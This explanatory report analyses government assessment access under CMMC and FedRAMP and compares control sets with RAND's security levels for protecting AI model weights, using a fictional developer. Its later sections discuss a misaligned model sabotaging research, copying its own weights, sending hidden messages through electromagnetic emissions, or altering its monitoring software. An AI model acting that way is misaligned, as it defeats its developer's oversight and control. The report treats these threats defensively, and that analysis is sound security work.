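The Defense Department moved more slowly than civilian agencies. When ChatGPT Mil launched on August 31, it offered version 5.4 of OpenAI's Terra model. Civilian agencies had by then been able to use GPT-5.6 for more than seven weeks. A person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. The delay may have come from a security review, the work of moving a model into a separate environment, or the launch schedule. A military office has reason to ask which it was, because only a security review would have produced more information about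 the model's security.

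## What assessors and agencies can see inside the company

Halyard, the invented AI developer, tunes a Navy model in a small enclave under CMMC and runs a separate government service for agencies. Both kinds of work let outsiders look inside the company, in four main ways:

- Documents, such as the system security plan, network diagrams and the list of weaknesses that the company has not yet repaired.
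- Live access during an assessment, when outsiders interview staff and watch systems work.
- Monitoring data from a service that is already running.
- Forensic access after an intrusion, which can include complete copies of disks.

Ordinary assessments rely on documents and live access, and mostly stay inside the assessment boundary. Forensic access can go well beyond it.

### Private assessors under CMMC

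Under NIST's assessment guide for the 110 requirements, a C3PAO can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and run tests. To check Halyard's login rule, an assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator how new accounts are set up, and then watch the administrator try to log in without a hardware key. The test shows whether the safeguard works as described, but the assessor doesn't have to try to break in.

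eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the section of Part 170 on these firms, requires all assessment work to take place on the information system inside the boundary. Halyard's training cluster, weight store and research are outside that boundary. The assessor may still learn a little about them, because the security plan has to explain how the enclave connects to other systems. If the enclave and the cluster share a network, the assessor can reasonably ask for more information.

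The records of an assessment end up in three places:

- Halyard keeps the evidence itself, such as policies and screenshots, for six years, under section 170.17 of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints.
- The assessment firm keeps its working papers and anything else it produced for six years.
- eMASS, a database that the government owns, receives the planning material, the final report and the certificate. It also receives the names of the evidence files and a "hash" of each one.

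A hash is a short string of characters that an algorithm computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, so Halyard can't improve its evidence after the assessment without detection. The government can use the hash to check a network diagram later without storing a copy, and nobody can practically rebuild the diagram from the hash. But the hash can't show that the diagram was accurate, and the assessors' working papers may describe the same network in words.

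The regulation also restricts who can be an assessor. Everyone at an assessment firm who takes part in an assessment needs a Tier 3 background investigation or its equivalent. The government reviews the firm for foreign ownership, control or influence, and the firm has 15 business days to report any change in what it disclosed. DIBCAC assesses the firm's systems against the Level 2 requirements. The Cyber AB can ask these firms for audit information, and it must also undergo a foreign-ownership review and a DIBCAC assessment, according to the regulation text reprinted by CustomsMobile.

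eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* sets further duties for individual assessors. They may not share what they learn with anyone outside the assessment unless the law requires it. They may handle assessment information only on their firm's equipment, but they may also examine evidence on the company's systems with the company's tools. A cautious developer should ask for this second arrangement, because it keeps the files on the developer's systems.

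The weakest point is probably the assessment firm's own network. A firm that has assessed 50 contractors holds notes on all their defenses, but it only has to protect those notes to Level 2, whose requirements don't mention APTs. Some of those contractors may need Level 3 themselves. An assessor who discovers a breach must tell the firm immediately, but neither section requires the firm to tell the company it assessed.

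### DIBCAC

DIBCAC's government assessors can enter a company under a contract clause separate from CMMC. DFARS clause 252.204-7020, *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), requires a contractor to provide any access to its facilities, systems and personnel needed for an assessment. The department has since renumbered the clause as 252.240-7997, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*.

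The clause provides for two kinds of government assessment. In a Medium assessment, officials review earlier assessments, study the company's documents and discuss them with staff. In a High assessment, they also have the company demonstrate that its safeguards work as the security plan describes. Both apply only to systems that must meet SP 800-171. At Halyard, those are the enclave and the systems that protect it, so DIBCAC has no general right to inspect the training cluster.

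Under eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, the CMMC office also investigates signs that a company's status may be wrong, including reports from a C3PAO or anyone who knows the company's security, and can then send DIBCAC. The government may therefore still learn of a serious problem despite an assessor's duty of confidentiality.

The military offices that award contracts learn much less than DIBCAC does. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) contains the current clause, under which the department posts the overall score, the date, the standard and a few identifying details to SPRS, but not the result for each requirement. The 2023 version also called for a brief description of the plan's architecture if a company had more than one plan, but the current version omits this.

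Before the department posts the score, the company has 14 business days to dispute it or supply more evidence. A High assessment may produce further documents, which the department keeps for internal use and protects as CUI. The department can also withhold trade secrets when it responds to public records requests. The clause sets no date for destroying these documents, and Part 170 refers readers to an internal manual for DIBCAC's record retention period.

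### FedRAMP and customer agencies

FedRAMP distributes documents more widely than CMMC does because it assesses a service once for many agencies. The FedRAMP office reads Halyard's certification package and the quarterly reports that follow. Live access usually goes to the independent assessor, who interviews the people running the service and examines its automated tests. On the older Rev5 track, the assessor also tries to break into the service, and the provider submits vulnerability scans and a list of open weaknesses every month.

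Under the 2025 version of FedRAMP's data-sharing standard, providers keep the package in a "trust center", a website with controlled access. FedRAMP, agency customers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies, can read it there. Providers must also keep older versions available for three years and track who has access.

The same standard directs providers to include enough information for an agency to make a decision, but to leave out details that would probably help an attacker get in. For example, Halyard can disclose that some servers lack a patch and explain how it is limiting the danger, without publishing the servers' addresses. This is a sensible compromise, though an agency may want the details that Halyard would rather omit.

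An agency considering the service can ask Halyard further questions, and Halyard can refuse at the risk of losing the sale. The agency also sees its own users' activity in whatever logs the service provides. Neither the agency nor the FedRAMP office has a routine reason to look at training or research systems unless they could affect the agency's data.

### DISA and the National Security Agency

DISA reads the FedRAMP evidence and the extra material for the impact level. It can learn something about the wider company because it also reviews the link between an IL5 service and the provider's corporate network.

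The contract can give the Defense Department more direct access. DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), clause 252.239-7010, gives the government or its representatives access to the government's data, the staff who work on the contract, and any facility that holds the data, for purposes such as audits and investigations. If Halyard kept military prompts in the same building as its training cluster, inspectors could enter the building, but that alone would not entitle them to examine the cluster.

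The department's defenders who monitor the gateway at IL4 and IL5 can see which systems connect and how much data moves. Where the encryption ends determines whether they can also read the prompts. They don't see traffic between Halyard's researchers and its training cluster, because that traffic never passes through the gateway.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, has helped test models for GenAI.mil. A former defense official involved in such tests told Nextgov that preparing a frontier model was "arduous". Officials had to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model would use, and anticipate what people would ask it. The NSA's tests covered intruders and the possibility that the model might escape.

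"Escape" could mean that the model uses its tools to reach data or systems officials never meant it to reach, or that someone copies the weights out of the environment. On the first reading, the NSA was treating the model itself as a possible attacker, which CMMC's requirements do not do.

This account comes from one anonymous official, and the published version includes no details about what the NSA could read, what it kept or whether it shared its findings with the developer. Testers who control the environment may be able to access the copy of the weights running there. Nothing in the account suggests that they also inspected OpenAI's or Google's training systems.

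The department can also learn about a developer without asking it. For national security systems, the Department of War's deviation includes a supply-chain clause that lets officials consider intelligence from any source about a contractor and its suppliers. Halyard would have no way of knowing what that intelligence contained.

### What changes after an intrusion

Outsiders can see much further into the company after an attack. The Department of Defense (2015) traced part of this access to a 2013 defense law, which lets its personnel examine the equipment and information of contractors with security clearances to assess the impact of a break-in. The resulting clause, DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), or 252.204-7012, also covers contractors without clearances. If an intruder affected Halyard's enclave, Halyard would have to:

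1. Look for signs that the intruder reached the Navy's information. The search covers the enclave and any other system on Halyard's networks that the intruder may have accessed as a result of the incident.
2. Report the incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it.
3. Send any malware it has isolated to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
4. Preserve images of the affected systems, along with relevant recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days, so that the department can ask for them. An image is a complete copy of a disk.
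5. On request, give the department access to any further information or equipment that it needs for forensic analysis.

Suppose the intruder takes over Halyard's identity system, uses it to enter the enclave, and then opens the weight store. No assessor had ever looked at the weight store, but Halyard now has to search it and probably image it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, so it fits on one ordinary drive:

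1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

The image of the weight store would therefore be another complete copy of Halyard's models, and Halyard would have to guard it as carefully as the original.

It is less clear that Halyard would have to hand this copy over. The clause defines "media" as devices that hold the department's information within a covered system, which includes the enclave but not the weight store. The duty to provide "additional information or equipment" extends beyond covered systems, but only to what the analysis needs. The department would have a strong case for the weight store's access logs, which could show where the intruder went. Its case for the weights would be much weaker, because investigators can usually trace an intruder's path without a copy of what was stolen.

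If the intruder attacked only the training cluster and did not affect the Navy's information or the systems that hold it, the clause would normally not apply. The department would then have no forensic rights under it, even if the intruder had stolen Halyard's best model.

The department has to guard Halyard's trade secrets against unauthorized release, but it may share them with law enforcement, counterintelligence investigators, organizations that help diagnose the attack, support contractors and others whose missions the information may affect. The incident report has less protection than the disk images because the clause treats the report as information that Halyard created for the government. The department can release the report for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits.

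For cloud services, DFARS clause 252.239-7010 has the same 90-day rule and the same duty to provide forensic access. A developer can also take on these duties without a contract with the department. If an aircraft-parts maker sends CUI to Halyard's hosted model, clause 7012 requires the parts maker to ensure that Halyard complies with the reporting, preservation and forensic terms.

| Outsider | What it can read | Interviews and tests | What it keeps | Reach into weights, training and research |
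|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PAO | Security plan, diagrams and other evidence for the enclave | Staff and safeguards inside the boundary | Working papers, for six years | Tuned weights in the enclave; otherwise only their connections to it |
| DIBCAC | The same, with earlier assessments | The same, with demonstrations in a High assessment | Scores and supporting documents; the clause sets no end date | As for a C3PAO |
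| FedRAMP office | Certification package and quarterly reports | Usually leaves these to the independent assessor | Its review records; the provider keeps old packages available for three years | The service's copy of the weights and its delivery path, as far as the package describes them |
| Customer agency | The package and its own users' logs | Can ask questions; testing depends on the contract | Depends on its own records rules | Normally none beyond the package |
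| DISA and the department's defenders | The package, IL evidence and gateway traffic | Contract staff and facilities that hold government data | The contract clause sets no period for assessment files | The service's copy; the corporate network only where it connects |
| NSA, for GenAI.mil | Not public | Looks for ways into and out of the model's environment | Not public | The running model, but no known access to training |
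| Defense Department investigators | Incident report, disk images and network recordings | Equipment that the forensic analysis needs | The clause sets no end date for what they receive | Any of them, if the intruder went there and the analysis needs it |

### What inspection catches and what it exposes

Letting outsiders in is most justified when a company has misjudged or misstated its own security. Logzone, a defense contractor, gave itself a nearly perfect score, but a Defense Department audit found it wildly inaccurate, which nobody could have learned from the score alone. The company paid roughly $500,000 to settle the resulting case in June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

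Outsiders can also catch honest mistakes before an attacker does. On the day the department suspended outside assessments, US agencies and 15 international partners warned that Russian attackers were targeting poorly configured routers at defense contractors, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. A company can overlook such a router for years because the person who set it up also checks it.

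But the documents that help an assessor would also help an intruder. A security plan identifies the tools that monitor the network and the machines with exceptions to security requirements. A list of open weaknesses is even more useful, because it also shows when the company expects to fix them. An attacker who has both can skip weeks of searching that the company might have noticed.

In January 2024, an intruder exploited a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device to get into a CISA system that held such documents, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Chemical facilities had used the tool to file site security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. In June, CISA notified the facilities that the intruder might have had access to this material. CISA said that the files were encrypted and that it had found no evidence that anyone copied the data.

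Although the incident does not prove that the government leaks security plans, it shows that an agency whose main job is cybersecurity can lose control of a system that stores them, and that one break-in can put many companies at risk at once. CMMC's hashes address part of this problem well. A thief who broke into eMASS would find the hash of Halyard's network diagram instead of the diagram, but could still find the assessment reports, which may reveal a good deal.

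For most contractors, the benefit of inspection probably outweighs this risk. A skilled intruder can discover much of a network's layout anyway, and lists of weaknesses go out of date as companies make repairs. For an AI developer, the balance depends heavily on which systems are inside the assessment boundary. The plan for Halyard's enclave would be of little use to someone who wants its unreleased models. A plan that covered the whole company would let assessors find problems on the training cluster, but a stolen copy would be far more valuable to an intruder.

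### Who looks inside since the suspension

The July suspension halted required assessments by private assessors and DIBCAC's Level 3 certifications, but left most of the government's access in place. A company can still hire an assessor voluntarily.

The forensic terms of clause 7012 and the clause that allows DIBCAC's Medium and High assessments both remain in force. A September memo directed contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. Washington Technology expects this to make the change harder to reverse than the original suspension.

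Fewer people now hold notes about Halyard's enclave, which slightly reduces the risk of a leak. But the first outsider to examine it may be a government assessor responding to a complaint or an investigator following up on an attack. A private assessor would have given Halyard a chance to fix its mistakes under less pressure.

### Limiting disclosure lawfully

A developer can reduce what outsiders learn without hiding anything that they have a right to see:

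- Keep weights, training and research on separate networks and storage from government data, and write down how the separation works. This limits forensic requests as well as assessments.
- Show evidence on the company's own screens where the rules allow it, and avoid sending copies.
- Prove that a safeguard works without revealing what it protects. An assessor who needs to check access to a tuned model can look at the permissions and logs without opening the file.
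- Give evidence files neutral names, because the names go into a government database even when the files don't.
- Have the contract with an assessment firm name the people who may see the company's records, require prompt notice of any breach, and provide for destruction of the records when the six years end.
- Mark trade secrets before an incident. Clause 7012 expects contractors to do this as far as practicable, and few people will do it carefully during the first 72 hours.
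- In FedRAMP packages, describe each risk accurately but leave out addresses, settings and other details that an attacker could use directly.
- Ask for forensic requests in writing, which the department's own procedures require of its contracting officers. If a request reaches the weight store, ask why the analysis needs it, and offer logs or supervised access on site.
- Encrypt preserved disk images and restrict who can open them. After 90 days, check with a lawyer before deleting them, since an investigation or lawsuit may require the company to keep them longer.
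- Never shrink the boundary on paper to keep out a system that really handles government data, and never delay a report to protect a secret. Either could turn a security problem into a False Claims Act case.

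## Checking the control sets against the theft of model weights

The government's control sets are designed to protect the government's data, so Halyard, the fictional AI developer, can meet them without protecting its best models. Another way to judge the control sets is to ask who might steal the model weights and which requirements would hinder them.

A company can't recall stolen model weights or watch how people use them. Many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

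### RAND's five security levels

The research organization RAND built a threat model for this kind of theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the strongest attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

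| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
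| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with help from a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

These budgets date from 2024 and may already be too high. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources.

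To sort safeguards into levels, RAND had experts estimate how likely each attacker was to succeed at each of the 38 attacks. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). A safeguard against an attack generally belongs at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1:

level = smallest k for which score(attack, attacker k) > 1

For example, bribing or persuading an employee scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five attackers, so the safeguards against it start at SL3. Training an agent to apply for a job at the company scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the safeguards against it start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in discussions with the experts.

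A score of 1 still leaves some risk. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds of success.

The levels also depend on expert judgment. Nobody has tested whether a company at SL4 can withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lower levels are therefore a more reliable guide than the upper ones.

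Even the lower levels include requirements that a developer might not meet. SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops but expected this to become less common.

### Where the government's control sets fit

RAND includes several government control sets among its safeguards:

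| Control set | Where RAND lists it | Examples of what else that level includes |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 (SP 800-171) | SL3 | A few centrally managed copies of the weights, which staff can use only through software that makes copying difficult |
| CMMC Level 3 | SL3 | An elite outside team that gets employee credentials and source code and tests the defenses |
| FedRAMP High | SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a security team of about 100 people |
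| IL6 | Not listed | SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for the most restricted Top Secret information, which is stricter than IL6's Secret |

Meeting one of these control sets satisfies only part of a RAND security level. FedRAMP High, for example, is one of about 40 safeguards that RAND adds at SL4, and a company also needs everything from SL1 to SL3 to reach that level.

The levels also cover more of the company. RAND considers the weights during training, research, internal use and public deployment, and when another organization runs the model on its own machines. Halyard could hold an IL5 authorization for its government service while its training cluster, outside the assessment boundary, barely reached SL1. A thief needs only one copy, so strong protection for the government service wouldn't make up for the weak cluster.

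There is also no exact conversion between the impact levels, which are based on how sensitive the government's data is, and RAND's levels, which are based on attackers. An assessor can't determine how they correspond either, because RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

NIST designed the extra requirements in CMMC Level 3 to counter APTs, but RAND expected the level to help against persistent nonstate attackers and placed it below both of the levels meant to stop states. RAND's assessment was partly a prediction, because the Defense Department was still finalizing Level 3 at the time. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that requirements designed to respond to APTs can keep them out.

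The table is most useful as a minimum. A developer that can't meet SP 800-171 on the systems that hold its weights has probably not reached SL3, but meeting it still leaves a lot to do.

### Testing individual controls

A draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), allows a closer comparison because it uses the government's own format. It describes what a developer would need to reach SL5 and was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

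The draft is an overlay, a published set of additions and changes that adapts a general control catalog to one kind of system. It takes 43 controls from 10 families, nearly all of them in SP 800-53, and adds instructions for protecting AI models. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. A full version would build on IL6. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online companion, IL6 combines FedRAMP High, the national security instruction CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and the department's additions to FedRAMP. Where two of these conflict, the one later in the list takes precedence.

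The attacker is the one at the bottom of RAND's table. The assets go beyond RAND's, which were only the weights:

- "Covered models", meaning those capable enough to need SL5 protection.
- Research and software that would help someone build a comparable model.
- Inputs, such as training data, which an attacker could poison.
- Outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate the model.

The standard is meant to protect the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their secrecy. But developers set the threshold for a covered model, so they could avoid much of the work by setting it high.

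Five of the controls show how the government's requirements compare.

**Running only approved software (CM-7(5)).** NIST already includes this control in its moderate and high baselines. CMMC Level 2 is looser, since a company can either allow only approved programs or block a list of forbidden ones. The SL5 version applies the control to "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the systems that work directly with the weights. Every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. The government's version would barely affect an ordinary office, but the SL5 version would change a research team's daily work.

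**Preventing data from leaving (SC-7(10)).** The government's version of this control is weaker than SL5's. FedRAMP's High baseline includes the control, which requires a provider to prevent unauthorized transfers and test whether it can. The provider can meet this requirement with software that looks for suspicious traffic. CMMC Level 2 has only a general requirement to monitor and control traffic at the boundary. Under SL5, hardware physically limits how much data can leave a weight enclave, so the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

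RAND suggests a similar limit at SL4 of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For Halyard's two-terabyte model, the limit would be:

2,000 GB × 0.05 = 100 GB a year

Stealing a complete copy would take 20 years. But a thief could shorten each weight from 16 bits to 4 and still have a useful model, which would cut the copy to 500 GB and the time to five years. Even a quarter of the shortened weights might be dangerous, and stealing them would take only 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. Halyard's limit would then be 10 GB a year, and stealing the same quarter of the shortened weights would take 12.5 years.

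However, 10 GB is only about 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments a model produces), or roughly 80 a second over a year. One or two nonstop chatbot conversations could use that up. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were practical. The limits suit a model that does research inside the company far better than one that serves the public.

**Encrypting traffic between sites (SC-8(1)).** Thiergart and colleagues note that FedRAMP requires government-validated encryption, but SL5 requires a higher level of validation for the devices that connect a developer's sites. SL5 also requires two such devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The government and its contractors can use a stronger option, encryption devices certified by the NSA, so a defense contract might help Halyard get better equipment than it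 could otherwise buy.

**AC-3(2) requires two people to approve critical actions**, and NIST leaves it out of all its baselines. SP 800-172, the source of CMMC's Level 3 requirements, includes a version, but it is one of the 11 requirements that the Defense Department chose not to use. The SL5 version applies especially to actions involving covered models or the keys that protect them. Under the government's baselines, one administrator with the right permissions can copy a file of weights alone, while SL5 would require a second, specially vetted employee to approve it. This is probably the most useful missing control for a developer worried about bribery, and it requires no new technology.

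**Screening staff (PS-3).** The government's screening is stronger. People who run an IL6 service need a Secret clearance. A company can ask the same questions and interview references, but it can't search the government's intelligence files. The SL5 standard uses a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's disclosure form, and says companies may need the government's help. But it covers many more people, because it assigns a sensitivity level to every position, including researchers, while the IL6 rule applies only to people who run the service.

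The comparison has limits. For ten of the 43 controls, the standard mostly tells developers to follow NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, so their presence doesn't prove that the government has overlooked something. Some important measures also don't match any control in SP 800-53, such as the construction rules for secure rooms, which come from the standards for places where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would decide whether its rooms qualified, and the drafters ask whether that provides enough assurance.

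The standard also requires AI chips to isolate the weights from the rest of the computer, even if an attacker has taken over that computer. SP 800-53 has a control for this isolation, SC-49, but NIST doesn't include it in any baseline. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A developer therefore can't reach SL5 today by buying better equipment. In 2024, RAND considered the level impossible to achieve, and the task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

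SL5 and IL6 serve different purposes, so SL5 is not simply the next step after IL6. Military users reach an IL6 service over the department's Secret network, while the SL5 network may not connect to any outside network. The task force designed the SL5 network for models that a developer uses internally, especially to automate AI research. A company might need IL6 for the model it sells and SL5 for the one it is still building.

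RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identifies 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model. Someone can pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation, which no limit on network traffic would prevent.

### The model itself as a threat

The attackers discussed so far are all people, but Thiergart and colleagues also consider a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights outside the company.

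CMMC and FedRAMP both cover software that acts for someone. CMMC's basic access requirements apply to "processes acting on behalf of authorized users" as well as to the users themselves. An AI agent that writes code for a Halyard engineer fits that description, so Halyard should limit what the agent can open. But the wording treats the agent as an extension of the engineer, so an agent that misuses access the engineer needs can still pass every login check.

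Some defenses against human spies would also work against a model. A hardware limit on outgoing data applies no matter who or what is trying to send it. Two-person approval also helps if both approvers are people and neither simply approves whatever the model suggests. Background checks and confidentiality agreements are useless against a model, and the threat of prison can't deter it the way it can deter an employee. A model also has an advantage over most insiders because the company may run thousands of copies of it and give them access to many systems at once.

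The first version of the standard contains no controls specifically for misaligned models. Its drafters argue that defenses against states overlap substantially with those a developer would need against such models, and they expect to address the threat more directly later. The *SL5 Control Catalog* lists "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional addition.

Still, the threat has already influenced some details of the standard. It confines experiments run by AI models to restricted environments outside the weight enclaves. It also requires metal shielding around certain computers, partly because an advanced model might vary their electromagnetic emissions to send a hidden message. The shielding would also stop a human spy from reading the emissions, so it is useful even to a developer who doubts that a model would do this.

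Leaving out the specific controls is reasonable for a document about buildings and chips, but it would be a serious gap in the final standard. A developer could keep every foreign spy away from its weights and still give a model permission to change the software that monitors it.

### AI assets in government rules

US law has started to treat AI models as something to protect. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act that became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover theft or unintended exposure, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and insider threats.

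Its definition of the asset covers an AI system that the department acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, expressly including source code, training data and model weights. The definition of CUI would exclude most of these if a company made them for its own commercial purposes.

Under the section, security should also be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of someone stealing or tampering with the technology. The department therefore has to consider what a thief could do with the model, as well as the direct harms that FIPS 199 grades.

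Priority goes to highly capable AI systems "of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. That standard is broad, because such systems can be unclassified, as at IL5, or secret, as at IL6. Neither level was designed for a cluster on which hundreds of researchers run experiments.

Three other parts of the text affect how much it would help:

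- It applies to companies with "a contract or other agreement". This seems to include the prototype agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, which CMMC probably did not reach.
- It covers only AI that the department acquires. If Halyard sells the Navy one model and keeps a better one for internal research, the better one appears to fall outside, unless the two share components.
- The insider threat that it names is in the department's own workforce. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the department could include a developer's researchers, but the text doesn't single them out.

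The department must, as far as feasible, base the framework on NIST's documents and add it to existing programs such as CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reads this as a direction to put the framework into both CMMC and the purchasing rules. The department is more firmly required to change the purchasing rules, or do something similar, than to use CMMC. It must also weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development, which gives developers a legal argument against the most disruptive measures.

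Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. It required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees by June 16, 2026, and the department doesn't have to publish that update, so outsiders can't judge progress from the deadline alone. A month after that deadline, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments. If it added AI requirements to CMMC in its present form, developers would mostly be scoring themselves on how well they protect their weights.

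US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) is about the department's own use of AI. It requires a department-wide policy covering attacks such as these:

- Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.
- Model extraction, in which someone reconstructs a model by studying its answers.
- Serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file.

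The policy was also due by June 16, and a report on the department's AI security was due to Congress by August 31. Section 1512 doesn't require the department to publish the report. The Congressional Research Service summary *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but the act puts them in section 1513. This matters to developers because section 1513 is the one that leads to requirements for contractors.

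NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, which it proposed in a concept paper in August 2025. There are separate versions for uses such as generative AI and AI agents, and one for AI developers. The overlays could supply much of the detail that section 1513 needs, but they are designed for organizations that start from the moderate baseline, which is sensible for an office chatbot. For a model that a state would spend $1 billion to steal, an overlay would have to add a great deal, or the developer would have to start from a higher baseline. The current requirements of CMMC, FedRAMP and the impact levels don't depend on these overlays.

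Congress is considering reporting duties as well. Neither FedRAMP's reporting rule nor the defense contract clause on cyber incidents normally covers a theft of weights that doesn't affect government data. Senate bill 4656 addresses reporting of weight theft. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described legislation in October that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

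A bill creates no duty until it becomes law, but Congress often passes defense measures as part of the annual defense authorization act, as it did with sections 1512 and 1513. A developer should therefore check the final fiscal 2027 act for reporting duties before writing its theft response plan.

### What Halyard would still have to add

Suppose Halyard has met all 110 CMMC requirements in its Navy enclave and earned a FedRAMP certification and an IL5 authorization for its government service. It now wants to protect all its weights to SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. RAND advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, so SL3 is a better first target than SL5.

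| Task | What the authorizations already supply | What Halyard has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weights | Records of the copies in the enclave and the government service | A search of the training cluster, weight store, test machines and laptops, then a move to a few managed locations |
| Limit access | Strong logins and controlled accounts inside the boundaries | The same on the cluster, with tools that let researchers run and tune a model without opening the file of weights |
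| Control copying | Records of changes to the government service | Approval by several people, including a senior executive, for every full copy, with no more than 20 people able to make one |
| Screen insiders | Background investigations for people with access to the IL5 service | Checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights |
| Fix software flaws | Scanning and patching inside the boundaries | Critical updates within seven days on production systems and two days on staff devices |
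| Guard the hardware | A secure data center for the government service's copy | Two locked or guarded entry points on every route to the training cluster, and regular searches for hidden devices |
| Test the defenses | Evidence that required safeguards work | A skilled outside team with source code and employee credentials that tries to reach the weights |
| Survive a failure | Several safeguards, but no requirement that each work alone | Two independent layers of defense, each able to protect the weights if the other fails completely |

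The search for copies should come first, since Halyard can't protect a copy it has forgotten. Extending the logins and patching to the cluster should be fairly quick because Halyard's engineers have already done both in the enclave. Changing how researchers use the weights will take longer and cause more complaints, because many popular tools for debugging and studying models require full access to the weights, and Halyard would have to replace or isolate those tools.

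Halyard would also need more security staff. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. Halyard has 900 employees, so it would need 45. For SL4, the figure is about 100, equal to a ninth of its current workforce.

RAND's levels deal only with theft, so Halyard should also check training data for poisoning and sign each approved model. It should give AI agents their own accounts with narrow permissions, and keep them from changing the systems that monitor them. It should decide in advance whom to tell if someone steals its weights, even where no law requires a report.

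Halyard has to start a few SL5 measures before it finishes SL3. If it expects to need SL5 by 2029, it has to choose suitable buildings and tell chip makers what it needs while they are still designing the chips.

None of this requires Halyard to move the training cluster inside an assessment boundary. It can voluntarily apply the same 110 requirements to the cluster and hire its own testers under strict confidentiality terms, though it would have no certificate to show a customer.

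## Whether the authorizing government can appear as an attacker

RAND designed its top security level to stop the most capable states. The United States is one of them, and it is also a customer of Halyard, the hypothetical AI developer. A US agency might want to read what Halyard's foreign customers type, or copy a model that Halyard has not released.

The control sets used by CMMC, FedRAMP and the impact levels mostly treat the authorizing government as a trusted party, not a possible attacker. The government writes the requirements, decides whether a service meets them, and has rights to examine the company's systems. It has little reason to write requirements against itself. However, the risk guidance that NIST publishes alongside the control sets does not leave this attacker out.

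### The government's place in the texts

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) defines an adversary as any "individual, group, organization, or government" that carries out or intends "detrimental activities". Its list of possible attackers includes nation-states, customers, partners and suppliers, with no exception for the home government.

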